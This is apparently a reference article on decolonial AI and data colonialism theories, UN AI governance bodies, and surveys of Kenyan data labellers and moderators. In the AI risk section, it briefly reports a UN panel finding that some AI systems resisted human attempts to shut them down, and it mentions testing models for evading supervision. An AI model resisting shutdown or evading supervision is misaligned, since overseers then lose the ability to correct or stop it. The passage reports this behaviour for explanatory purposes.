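# Decolonial AI, data colonialism and Global South critiques of the AI risk agenda at the United Nations

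## What are decolonial AI, data colonialism and the AI risk agenda?

Decolonial AI, data colonialism and digital colonialism are three overlapping bodies of scholarship and campaigning that describe the AI industry as a continuation of colonialism. Their proponents argue that companies in a few rich countries take data and cheap labour from poorer countries, keep most of the value, and set the rules without them. The idea has spread quickly since the late 2010s. According to The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the 2018 article that set out data colonialism has more than 2,000 citations on Google Scholar, and an article on digital colonialism has more than 1,000.

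The AI risk agenda developed alongside this work but largely separately from it. It consists of research, testing and diplomacy that address the most serious harms AI might cause, up to human extinction. Both are relevant to debates at the United Nations, where most member states are developing countries and governments have argued about AI increasingly often since 2023.

### The vocabulary of the colonial critique

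The Global South is a loose name for the poorer or formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, finds the term useful for building solidarity but warns that it hides wide differences in political regime, level of development and AI strategy. The term also leaves out subjugated groups inside rich countries. China fits it badly, and observers have described the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital investment abroad, both as neocolonialism and as an alternative to Western domination.

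Colonialism in the strict sense is formal political rule by one society over another. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the word coloniality for what outlasts that rule. *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (Quijano, 2007), first published in Spanish about two decades earlier, describes how European colonisers sorted conquered peoples into races, divided work along the same lines, and made their own way of producing knowledge the standard for everyone. In Quijano's view, the racial hierarchy, the division of labour and the standard of knowledge all survived independence. He sees coloniality as the main framework within which exploitation between peoples takes place, but not as an explanation for every form of exploitation.

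Data colonialism is the thesis of the media scholars Nick Couldry, in London, and Ulises Mejias, in New York State. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) argues that companies now organise daily life to yield a continuous flow of data, and that this amounts to appropriating human life itself as a resource. Couldry and Mejias mean "colonialism" literally, by reference to its historical function of dispossessing people to fuel a new phase of capitalism. On their account, people everywhere lose out, including in London, and the companies that gain include Alibaba and Tencent as well as Amazon and Google.

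Digital colonialism is a broader charge about domination between countries. Kwet, in *Digital colonialism*, defines it as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially, through ownership of software, hardware and network connections. These include cloud servers, undersea cables, operating systems and app platforms. Kwet directs the charge at the United States and considers it misleading to treat China as an equal contender, since most of China's technology industry is dominant only at home.

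Decolonial AI is a research programme for people who build and study AI. Two of its three founding authors worked at the AI company DeepMind and the third, Png, at Oxford. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) coined "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms reproduce colonial patterns when they allocate resources, create labour markets or shape political behaviour. They proposed three tactics. AI researchers should examine the assumptions in their technical work as they do it. Knowledge should flow both ways between the margins and the centres of power. The field should also renew the political and emotional ties between communities on which solidarity depends.

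A case from Kwet's work on South African schools shows how these approaches differ. Microsoft proposed to the country's education department that it collect data on each user from school onwards and, for those who kept their Microsoft accounts, into adulthood. Kwet objects to the ownership, because a US company would control tools and records on which a foreign public service depends. For Couldry and Mejias, a pupil in Ohio would have much the same grievance, because the wrong is turning a childhood into raw material. A researcher following Mohamed and colleagues would look at any algorithm that ranked or flagged the pupils, and ask whose idea of a good student it encoded and whether South Africans had a say in its design.

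These complaints need different remedies. A state-owned data centre in Pretoria would partly address the complaint about foreign ownership, but it would do nothing about the extraction of data from pupils, and a government might well extract more. Readers therefore need to work out which complaint a government is making when it borrows the language of colonialism.

Couldry and Mejias draw some of these boundaries themselves in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022). They trace the link between colonialism and computing to a 2010 paper on "postcolonial computing" and name Quijano's concept of coloniality as a common root of their own work and other Latin American scholarship. They worry that Kwet's account barely addresses knowledge and could be redescribed as surveillance capitalism in a neocolonial setting. They also observe that Mohamed and colleagues focus on algorithmic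 practice and its reform rather than the wider data economy.

Many other writers use the labels more loosely. *Colonialismo digital* (García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, 2026) reviewed 51 academic studies and found three rival meanings of "digital colonialism": a metaphor that likens data to minerals, a new colonial stage with technology companies at its centre, and a direct extension of historical colonial domination. The reviewers would keep the term only for the third. They also found that lead authors based in the Global North wrote 36 of the 51 studies, even though this literature is about who gets to produce knowledge. That count may understate the Global South's role in the critique, because the review covered only academic publications in English and Spanish and so could not capture campaigning. *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) credits digital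 rights activists from the Global South with actively developing the critique.

### The AI risk agenda

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm. Existential risk is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers usually distinguish two routes to such harm. One is misuse, such as using an AI system to help make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it. In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, said that science cannot currently rule out a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether a system causes it by itself or people with bad intentions use one to cause it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report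 on AI governance*, 2026).

Rudaw reported that the Panel found some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, so loss of control is no longer a largely theoretical worry. The ability to switch a system off is a basic safeguard. Evidence that it can fail is directly relevant to whether people will keep control of more capable systems, even though resisting a shutdown is far from causing a catastrophe.

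The agenda's main practical tool is safety testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies and government institutes test these models for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with weapons, breaking into computer networks or evading supervision. The results can inform decisions about release.

In diplomacy, the AI risk agenda has advanced mainly through a series of summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria were among the signatories, so the agenda had some backing from governments of the Global South from the start. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing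 severe risks. Paris hosted the next summit in February 2025, followed by New Delhi in February 2026. As the official titles changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", the programme widened.

The summits also led to a scientific report. The UK government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. Bengio presented it in Paris. He cautioned there that the race between technology companies could have harmful effects, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

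### The UN forums

A summit's host decides whom to invite, but all 193 UN member states have a seat and one vote each in the General Assembly. This equality is a large part of the Assembly's appeal to countries that feel shut out elsewhere. AI comes up there in several settings, which produce very different kinds of document.

| Setting | What it produces | Whose words they are |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly debates, above all the general debate each September | National speeches | One government's |
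| Security Council meetings | Speeches by the 15 members and invited speakers; sometimes a negotiated resolution | One speaker's, unless the Council adopts a text |
| Group of 77 and China (G77) | Joint statements | Agreed among 134 developing countries |
| General Assembly resolutions, including the Global Digital Compact | Negotiated texts | Agreed or voted on by the whole membership |
| Scientific Panel | A yearly report and shorter briefs | 40 experts' |
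| Global Dialogue | Speeches and a summary | The speakers', then the two co-chairs' |

The Security Council held a meeting on AI in July 2023, but the institutions that now matter most came later, through the General Assembly. In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments decided to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but left the details to further talks. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) describes months of difficult negotiation led by Costa Rica and Spain before all 193 states reached consensus in August 2025.

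The outcome was resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It provides for a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The members write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the resolution gives governments no part in approving it. But governments chose the members, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that they did so by a recorded vote of 117 to two.

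The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. At the first, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, speakers raised concerns from both camps. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for wider access for the billions of people whom AI has not yet reached, and insisted that any future agreement put safety first. The resolution required only a summary by the co-chairs from that meeting, not a negotiated outcome. For the second Dialogue, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page places in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments on the wording of "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact.

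### Why agreed texts are blander than speeches

A minister can call the AI industry colonial in a speech, which needs the approval of only one government. A joint G77 statement has to be acceptable to 134 countries, some of which are seeking investment from AI companies. A resolution that sponsors hope to pass by consensus also has to be acceptable to the United States, the European Union and China. When someone objects to a phrase, negotiators tend to drop it or find wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

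Tony Oweke represented the 134-country bloc in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Scientific Panel and more say in nominating experts. Global North countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Governments agreed much more easily on protecting the Panel from large technology companies. They could not settle a full set of operating principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague" resolution out of political expediency.

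Successive drafts of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) applied the words "non-military domain" more and more broadly. In the second revision, the words described only the Global Digital Compact. The third revision applied them to the resolution itself, and the fourth, dated 17 July, also applied them to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The final version kept that restriction, so military AI, which worries many decolonial scholars and many safety researchers, fell outside the remit of both bodies.

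The adopted resolution contains neither the word "colonial" nor the word "catastrophic". It refers to "closing the digital divides" and to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, phrases that almost no government would object to. The absence of a word from such a text is therefore weak evidence about what states believe. A contentious phrase that remains after negotiation is much stronger evidence, since many governments must at least have tolerated it. National speeches, such as those of September 2026, show most directly what a government chooses to say for itself, but they commit no one else. The Panel's reports are a separate category, because the people who write them are responsible for the science and do not speak for states.

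### Two questions about influence and risk

Developing countries may have drawn their arguments about AI at the UN from this scholarship, but similar wording is not enough to show that they did. Governments of the Global South were protesting against technological dependence and unequal trade decades before anyone wrote about data colonialism, and they could have reached the same conclusions about AI on their own. A convincing case for influence needs a distinctive phrase or a citation, a person who carried the idea from a university or campaign into a negotiation, and evidence that the scholarship came first. Ideas may also have travelled from activists and diplomats to academics.

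The other question is whether the scholars accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. They might reject the idea, redefine catastrophe to include what colonised peoples have already suffered, or simply accept it. They might also grant the danger but dispute its priority, arguing that attention to future disaster draws money and political effort away from harms happening now. This is the distraction argument. Mohamed and colleagues took a position as early as 2020, when they discussed the Asilomar principles, a 2017 set of AI guidelines that they read as focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI. They called both "critical issues", but objected that the guidelines overlooked who would feel the risks to peace and security first, people in the conflict zones of developing countries, and did not address whose values the principles represented.

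## How does the theory of data colonialism work, and does the comparison hold?

The scholars who developed the idea that data companies behave like colonial powers disagreed about whether it was a metaphor or a statement of fact. The difference affects what a government could do with the idea. A metaphor can make an inequality easier to see, but if colonialism is literally under way again, demands for repair and independence may follow.

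### From metaphor to literal claim

Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016), in *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession*, introduced the term while examining how personal data becomes valuable. A photograph of a meal on Instagram is worth almost nothing by itself. It becomes valuable when a company links it to the user's earlier posts, contacts and movements, and to similar information about millions of other people. Users produce all of this data, but only the company can combine it and profit from it.

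Thatcher and colleagues explained this imbalance with an idea from the geographer David Harvey. Karl Marx had treated the seizure of land and other assets as an early stage that capitalism had left behind. Harvey argued that such seizures never stopped, and called them accumulation by dispossession. For Thatcher and colleagues, the licence agreement that appears when someone installs an app is one means of dispossession. Few people read it, and those who accept it give up the right to control their data. They explained the imbalance through capitalism and used colonialism as "one metaphor", which they preferred to the popular picture of the internet as an open frontier for pioneers. In their metaphor, everyday life is the territory and companies are the colonisers.

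In their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias insist that there is "nothing metaphorical" about the new era they describe. They worry that loosely calling everyone a serf of Silicon Valley would leave the underlying economic order untouched.

Couldry and Mejias mean literally that data colonialism is a form of colonialism, because they define colonialism by its function, dispossession on a vast scale that comes to seem natural. On that definition, the Spanish seizure of the Americas and today's collection of data are two cases of the same thing. In 2024 they told D'Alton, who interviewed them for the LSE Review of Books, that this function has stayed the same while the contexts and methods of colonialism have always varied. They do not claim that using a phone resembles living through the conquest of Peru, and they say that data colonialism is "certainly not a new slavery".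 Arun (2025), in *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, observes that their later book, *Data Grab* (2024), disclaims a "literal comparison" with historical colonialism. Their literal claim is therefore only about the category to which data collection belongs, and whether it succeeds depends on whether function is the right test of colonialism.

### How daily life becomes a resource

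Land existed before colonisers arrived, but data about a person's day exists only if someone arranges the day so that it leaves a usable record. Couldry and Mejias illustrate this with a shopping list. A list on paper is not data in their sense, but a list in Google's note-taking app is, because it sits in an outside company's infrastructure and can contribute to that company's profits. The clearest case is when algorithms collect information across all the app's users to see what people are making lists of.

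A company first provides a place where people can do something useful or pleasant, such as messaging friends or recording a run. Couldry and Mejias call this place a "data territory" if its owner automatically captures everything people do there and keeps exclusive control of the record. Inside it, people form "data relations", which are dealings with friends, employers or shops that also produce data for a third party. The company then combines the records to predict and influence what people will do. Much of the data is never sold because, as Couldry and Mejias explained to D'Alton, companies often gain more by keeping it for their own use. Even data that earns nothing yet can raise a firm's stock market value.

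In Marx's account, exploitation takes place at work. The people who label data for AI systems fit that description, but the users in this theory contribute data while relaxing or talking to their families. The industry that benefits is much larger than social media. Couldry and Mejias call it the "social quantification sector" and include in it makers of internet-connected fridges and cars, data brokers, and companies such as Netflix and Airbnb whose services depend on processing data about their customers.

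In a November 2018 lecture, Couldry listed four features that historical and data colonialism share. *Colonised by data* (Pirogan, 2019) summarises the lecture. The table lists the features with examples from the pair's other work.

| Shared feature | Historical colonialism | Data colonialism |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation of resources | Land, natural resources and labour | Human experience and action, in the form of data |
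| New social relations | Subjection to an external power | Data relations, designed to maximise collection |
| Concentration of value | A few European nations | A few corporations |
| A justifying ideology | A civilising mission | Convenience, connection and scientific progress |

Couldry also compared online terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a document in which Spanish conquerors set out their demands to indigenous people in a language the listeners did not understand. In both cases, the weaker party knows little about what it is accepting. The penalties for refusing differ, and Couldry acknowledged that nobody threatens app users with violence.

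*Data Grab* offers a second scheme, the "four X's" of explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. Mavrlja (2024), in *Mejias and Couldry's Data Grab*, emphasises the book's account of ideology, in which promises of a safer home or contact with loved ones serve the purpose that the civilising mission once did. This parallel is the easiest to accept, although most industries promise to improve people's lives and most of them are not colonial.

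### A school platform in South Africa

Kwet's research on South African schools offers a test case for the theory. The Michael and Susan Dell Foundation has offered provincial governments a platform called Data Driven District, which tracks teachers and pupils and collects data on grades, attendance and "social issues". Schools upload the records weekly, and the eventual aim is to monitor behaviour and performance in real time.

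When a pupil often misses school on Fridays, a teacher who keeps a paper register can interpret her absences, perhaps knowing that she looks after a younger brother. Once those absences are entered on the platform, software can compare them with thousands of other entries, and officials who have never met her can act on them. She still has her attendance record, but in Couldry and Mejias's view she has lost some control over how other people know and judge her.

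A child at a state school does not set the terms either. A provincial government decides whether to adopt the platform, and she can hardly opt out. Couldry and Mejias do not think a consent form would solve the problem, because they consider consent "beside the point" when monitoring is continuous. They also oppose paying people for their data, because payment would make the collection look legitimate.

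Who gains is less clear. Couldry and Mejias define data partly by its collectors' intent to profit from it, but here a foundation supplies the software, and the obvious users of the records are officials who manage schools. Kwet documents a clearer commercial gain elsewhere in the same school system, where Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments. Many poor families rely on a free device, so whoever provides it also chooses the software. Children who use Microsoft's or Google's products for years may still prefer them as adults, including those who become software developers. A supplier would have this advantage even if it never collected any grades. The South African case therefore supports Kwet's argument about ownership more strongly than it supports the theory that data itself is the new colonial resource.

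### Why the theory is not a North–South claim

Couldry and Mejias count people in rich countries among the colonised. One of the opening examples in *The Costs of Connection* is the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, who had fainting spells and turned to an app that reminded her to drink water. They treat her story as a small instance of colonisation by data, because a distant company now helped regulate her body and could profit from it. *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025) applies the same theory to developments in the US government.

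They do expect the harm to fall hardest on the groups that earlier colonialism injured, which include minorities in rich countries as well as most people in formerly colonised ones. That gives developing countries a particular grievance, but not an exclusive one. A minister who used the theory accurately at the UN would have to acknowledge that it also describes companies as colonising people in rich countries such as Canada and Germany.

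The theory would also be awkward for some of the governments most likely to find it attractive. Couldry and Mejias see China and the West as the two poles of the new colonial power, and expect India to become important in the longer term. They also warn that "technological sovereignty" can be as much of a threat as data colonialism when governments practise it as nationalism and protectionism, and give Russia and Iran as examples.

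Their political project is the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the states that tried to stay out of both Cold War camps. It seeks an alternative to Silicon Valley and the Chinese Communist Party, and it appeals to individuals and communities as well as governments. Its principles include boycotts of extractive technologies, refusal of "free" products from large technology companies, and taxes and sanctions to repair the damage from those companies. A finance ministry in a developing country might welcome the taxes but might be less keen on the principle that people should regain control of the data they generate, because this would also restrict what the state could collect.

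### Kwet's alternative

Kwet's theory of digital colonialism focuses on US ownership of infrastructure and makes a claim about rich and poor countries that data colonialism lacks. In a 2019 article in *Race & Class*, Kwet argued that US multinationals use their monopoly power to extract resources through rent and surveillance. In his theory, undersea cables and cloud server farms serve the purpose that railways, ports and heavy machinery served for European empires. State power is also involved, because US technology companies shared information with the National Security Agency, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

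On this account, dependence reinforces itself, because a company with more data can build better AI services, which attract more users, who supply more data. Free and open-source software once offered poorer countries a way out, since anyone could study, run and modify it. Microsoft objected when Peru's government tried to adopt it. Cloud computing then made this option much less effective, because programs now run on machines that the large companies own.

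Kwet supports the focus on the United States with figures from the economist Sean Starrs on the profits of the world's largest listed companies. US firms took 76 percent of profits in software and IT services, compared with 10 percent for Chinese firms. The figures predate the boom in generative AI, and a share of world profits does not measure control over any particular country. Still, the gap is large enough to make it hard to describe the two countries as equal digital empires.

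Couldry and Mejias say their theory differs from Kwet's on cause and effect. In Kwet's theory, companies profit from inequalities that colonialism left between countries. In theirs, taking data is itself a new kind of colonial appropriation, and it can create inequalities where none existed. Kwet's claim is narrower and easier to check, because researchers can find out who owns a cable or an operating system and who holds a cloud contract.

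In 2017 the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned scholars against treating every unequal relationship between countries as neocolonial, partly because doing so casts formerly colonised countries as helpless victims. India is a good counterexample to this portrayal. Kwet (2019) himself reports, in *Digital colonialism is threatening the Global South*, that Facebook had to cancel Free Basics there. Activists elsewhere also attacked Free Basics, a free phone service limited to selected websites, as digital colonialism. A government may still be able to set the terms when a foreign company dominates a market.

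### Does the comparison hold?

The most obvious difference from historical colonialism is the absence of conquest and slavery. According to Couldry and Mejias, the communication scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued in 2019 that the data industry's methods are not colonial because they do not involve brutal physical violence. Segura and Waisbord considered "data extractivism" an adequate term for the exploitation.

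Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism does not rely on violence as historical colonialism did, but they deny that this difference is decisive. They argue that colonial powers always used a variety of methods, and that law and "scientific" data collection partly replaced force as colonial rule became established. In his lecture, Couldry added that today's companies can do without violence because they can rely on a capitalist order that already structures people's lives, whereas historical colonialism came before industrial capitalism and helped create it.

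This explains how colonial rule was maintained better than it explains how it began. Surveyors and clerks could do their work because soldiers had usually come first. Without violence as a condition, the functional definition also becomes very broad. English landowners who enclosed common fields took a resource on a large scale and made the taking look natural, but most people would not call that colonialism. The definition seems to need a further condition, most obviously rule by outsiders, which Kwet's theory meets. Couldry and Mejias could answer that a company is an outside power to everyone it monitors, but that stretches the idea a long way when a London company monitors Londoners.

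Land is also scarce in a way that data is not. Farmers cannot plant a field that settlers have taken, but a person still has their information after a company copies it. Google made a related point in January 2019, one day after it was fined for privacy violations, by comparing data to sunlight rather than oil. Couldry and Mejias dismissed that comparison as an illusion that conveniently avoids questions about protecting the individual.

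Thatcher and colleagues give a better answer, which is that users lose the right to control their data. Arun, a legal scholar at Yale, explains that contract and trade secret law enforce this loss by letting companies keep exclusive control of the data they gather. The people the data describes cannot access it, even though anyone could in principle copy it. The loss may also be harder to reverse than the loss of land, since nobody can be certain of recalling every copy of a dataset.

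The objection does weaken claims of national loss. A government can count the tonnes of copper that left its mines and estimate their value, but it cannot value its citizens' data the same way, because single records are worth almost nothing until a company links them. A demand for compensation would need some other basis, such as a share of the profits or damages for lost control.

Arun, a sympathetic reader, objects that comparing data with land suggests it has a raw form, when the people who build datasets decide how to classify those they describe, by gender, race or something else. She thinks the harm is more like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers than stealing its land or oil. Couldry and Mejias had partly anticipated this objection in 2019, when they rejected the slogan that data is the new oil and called data a social construct. But Arun finds that *Data Grab*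 blames AI and its algorithms for putting people into damaging categories, although they were often already in those categories in the datasets. On the South African platform, for example, a pupil's troubles may begin when someone decides what counts as a "social issue", well before anyone profits from the answer.

Arun also thinks the book is too optimistic about the law. It mostly treats law as a source of protection, whereas law made the colonial land grab and slavery possible. Today, companies lobby for rules that suit them, including at the World Trade Organization, which is why Arun has proposed "corporate imperialism" as a helpful framework. Couldry and Mejias trusted the law less in their 2019 article on regulation. They drew on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and defender of colonial conquest, who described how European powers seized territory outside the law and then converted "effective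 occupation" into legal title. They argued that the data industry has no better right to keep the data it has gathered. That argument answers much of Arun's complaint and is more useful to treaty negotiators than the image of a land grab, because it directs attention to the rules that turn possession into ownership.

Calzati (2021) makes a more basic criticism in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism" Propositions for Investigating the Realpolitik of Today's Networked Ecology*. He calls the theory essentialist, meaning that it treats colonialism, the data industry and the human self as having fixed natures and neglects the material history that shaped them. He emphasizes this especially when discussing China, and recommends ethnographic research alongside teaching inspired by data activism.

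Couldry and Mejias reply that a general theory can identify a pressure that companies and governments exert almost everywhere without assuming that it has the same result everywhere. This answers the complaint that they ignore local differences, but China remains a problem. They define data colonialism by the pursuit of profit, yet they describe the Chinese Communist Party's model as motivated by control. Unless they widen the definition to include control, the theory covers China's profit-seeking companies but only part of what happens to data there.

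Finally, capitalism alone might explain all of this. Companies collect data because it is profitable and because their rivals do the same, whether their users live in Seattle or Nairobi. Thatcher and colleagues explained the dispossession using only Harvey's theory of capital. Couldry and Mejias answer that capitalism cannot be separated from colonialism, since colonial profits helped create industrial capitalism and slave plantations pioneered its close control of workers. They also think that coloniality explains why AI companies so confidently treat everything humanity has produced as material for their models. They fear that critics who blame only a deviant form of capitalism, as they believe Shoshana Zuboff does in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, will settle for reforming a few companies.

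The historical argument is persuasive, but a practice does not become colonial merely because the economic system behind it has colonial origins. The colonial explanation is most useful where it explains what the profit motive does not, such as why some countries own the infrastructure and others rent it, or why harm falls so heavily on peoples whom empires once ruled. It adds much less to the example of a novelist and her water app, which capitalism explains about as well with fewer disputed premises. The comparison is therefore strongest for relations between historically unequal peoples, although Couldry and Mejias meant their theory to apply much more widely.

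## What does the evidence on data labour show?

Data labour is the paid work of labelling, rating and moderating the material that developers use to train AI systems. It is the part of the colonial critique that researchers can check most directly, because companies set these workers' hours and pay them a wage that researchers can compare with wages elsewhere. Companies rarely put a price on the data they collect from users. Much of the recent evidence on data labour comes from Kenya, where workers' organisations helped to gather it.

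### What data workers do and who hires them

A labeller might outline every pedestrian in a street photograph so that a driving system can learn to recognise people. Techweez (2026) describes staff at the Nairobi centre of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, labelling images and videos and reviewing recorded conversations. A rater reads a chatbot's two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model to favour similar answers. A moderator looks at posts that may show beheadings or child abuse and decides whether they stay online. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) points out that these decisions also become training data for automated filters. Moderators therefore help to build AI even when the client mainly wants harmful posts removed.

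Some AI companies contract with outsourcing firms, which employ staff under human managers, often in an office. Others post small tasks on online platforms, where software manages the workers. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers use platforms such as Microworkers, Appen and Clickworker, and that they count as independent "work providers" rather than employees.

Both arrangements put another company between the client and the worker, but that company may do little to manage the work. Grace told Tech Policy Press that all of Sama's work on Meta's AI products took place on Meta's software and that Sama only tracked the time. Meta could direct the work closely without employing the workers.

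Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 such firms, with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Their clients are mainly in North America and Europe, though the researchers had client information for only seven firms. The map is better evidence of where the industry operates than of its size, since the accompanying figures list more than three million employees for one outsourcing firm. The industry also doesn't divide simply between North and South, since six of the 17 firms have their headquarters in Africa and one works for South African companies, including Standard Bank and Vodacom.

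### What workers have told researchers

The early research relied mostly on interviews and fieldwork. For a 2022 study of Latin American data work, Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients and analysed 210 instruction documents. They found that the instructions reflected the client's worldview, and that workers who depended on the income had little opportunity to question it. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) summarises their argument that the industry undervalues data work, which feeds demand for cheaper data, and hides it, which makes AI look fully automated. Miceli later set up the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers in Kenya, Venezuela, Germany and elsewhere investigate their own workplaces.

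*Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, draws on fieldwork in East Africa and calls AI an "extraction machine". Graham also directs Fairwork, a project that rates employers. Fairwork found "a broader culture of fear" at Sama, according to Pidoux and colleagues, but also acknowledged that the firm's managers engaged with the findings and committed to improvements.

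Interviews can show why a worker obeys an instruction she thinks is wrong, but not how many workers are in her position. Two newer surveys give figures on pay and conditions. Pidoux and colleagues ran one with the African Content Moderators Union, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports the other.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Pidoux and colleagues |
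|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 134 data workers in Kenya | 81 workers, nearly all moderators and mostly in Kenya |
| Recruitment | Messaging channel of a workers' collective | The union's own network |
| Monthly pay | Most common band was $200–300 | 47 of 58 earned $500 or less |
| Kenyan average, for comparison | $540 | $590 |
| Working time | 65 worked 40–60 hours a week | 38 of 62 worked more than eight hours a day |
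| Strain | 60 saw graphic content every day | 54 of 63 reported high emotional stress |

Neither sample is representative. People who join a workers' collective or a union network are more likely than others to have a grievance, and 67 of the 81 respondents to the union survey were unemployed when they answered it. Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama labeller and quality analyst, is an author of both surveys, so they are not fully independent. A random sample would be hard to obtain. No official register of African data workers seems to exist, and of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

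Many workers in the union survey had insecure jobs. Of the 63 people who described their contracts, 15 had contracts of under three months and seven had no contract. Twenty of 55 respondents had had short contracts renewed at least three times, 18 of them at Sama. A person could therefore work at a firm for years and still be a few weeks from losing the job.

The most useful result in Wilson and colleagues' survey is that respondents who saw graphic material most often earned no more than the others, even after the researchers accounted for hours and experience. Companies sometimes suggest that disturbing work pays better. The two surveys are weaker evidence about health, because they relied on people's own reports of exposure and stress rather than on clinical examinations. Other studies of moderators have found secondary trauma and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder.

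In the same survey, 79 of the 134 respondents reported having worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI. These counts may include workers who meant a client whose work they did through a contractor. The contracts leave workers unsure who employs them, and Pidoux and colleagues found the same ambiguity when several of their respondents named both an outsourcing firm and a platform such as Facebook as their employer.

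### Who got what from OpenAI's Kenyan contract

The best-known figures in this debate are several years old and come from Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in Time magazine. He reported that OpenAI had hired Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. In contracts signed in late 2021, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 of that, depending on seniority and performance.

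Labellers received between 11 and 16 cents of every dollar OpenAI paid for an hour of their work. The rest was not necessarily profit for Sama, which said the price also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. Outsiders cannot separate Sama's costs from its margin without seeing its accounts. But OpenAI could have raised the labellers' pay cheaply. An extra dollar an hour would have raised the contract price by 8 percent and the lowest take-home wage by about three quarters, assuming the whole dollar reached the worker.

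Sama ended that contract early, in 2022. Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa* reported that the company left content moderation the next year but kept labelling data for Meta. That business has also shrunk sharply. In February 2026, Sama workers told Swedish journalists that they had seen intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people undressing and having sex. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and in April Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported the redundancies. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reported that the workers received six days' notice.

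Meta and Sama disagree about the reason. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* reports that Meta told the BBC that Sama did not meet its standards, while Sama said nobody had notified it of any failure. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta was punishing people for speaking out. The timing is consistent with that allegation but does not prove it.

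Pay does not seem to have risen much since the OpenAI contract. Someone in the most common pay band in Wilson and colleagues' survey who worked 40 to 60 hours a week would earn roughly $0.77 to $1.73 an hour, which is no better than the labellers' wages in Time's report. But the jobs differ, and the survey did not record whether pay was before or after tax, so the comparison cannot establish a trend.

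Low rates also occur outside large companies. *GENDIS* (2026), which presents a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, reports paying nine annotators the research institution's standard rates for short-term consultants in each country. These were about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya. All three teams did the same kind of task, and most of the annotators had degrees. Their location affected their pay even though the paper treats fair compensation as an ethical matter and published the figures for that reason.

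### The Kenyan court cases

Kenyan judges have had to decide whether a company can owe duties to workers it never formally hired. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022, alleging human trafficking and poor mental health support. He said he had earned about $2.20 an hour, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* page on his case. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate".

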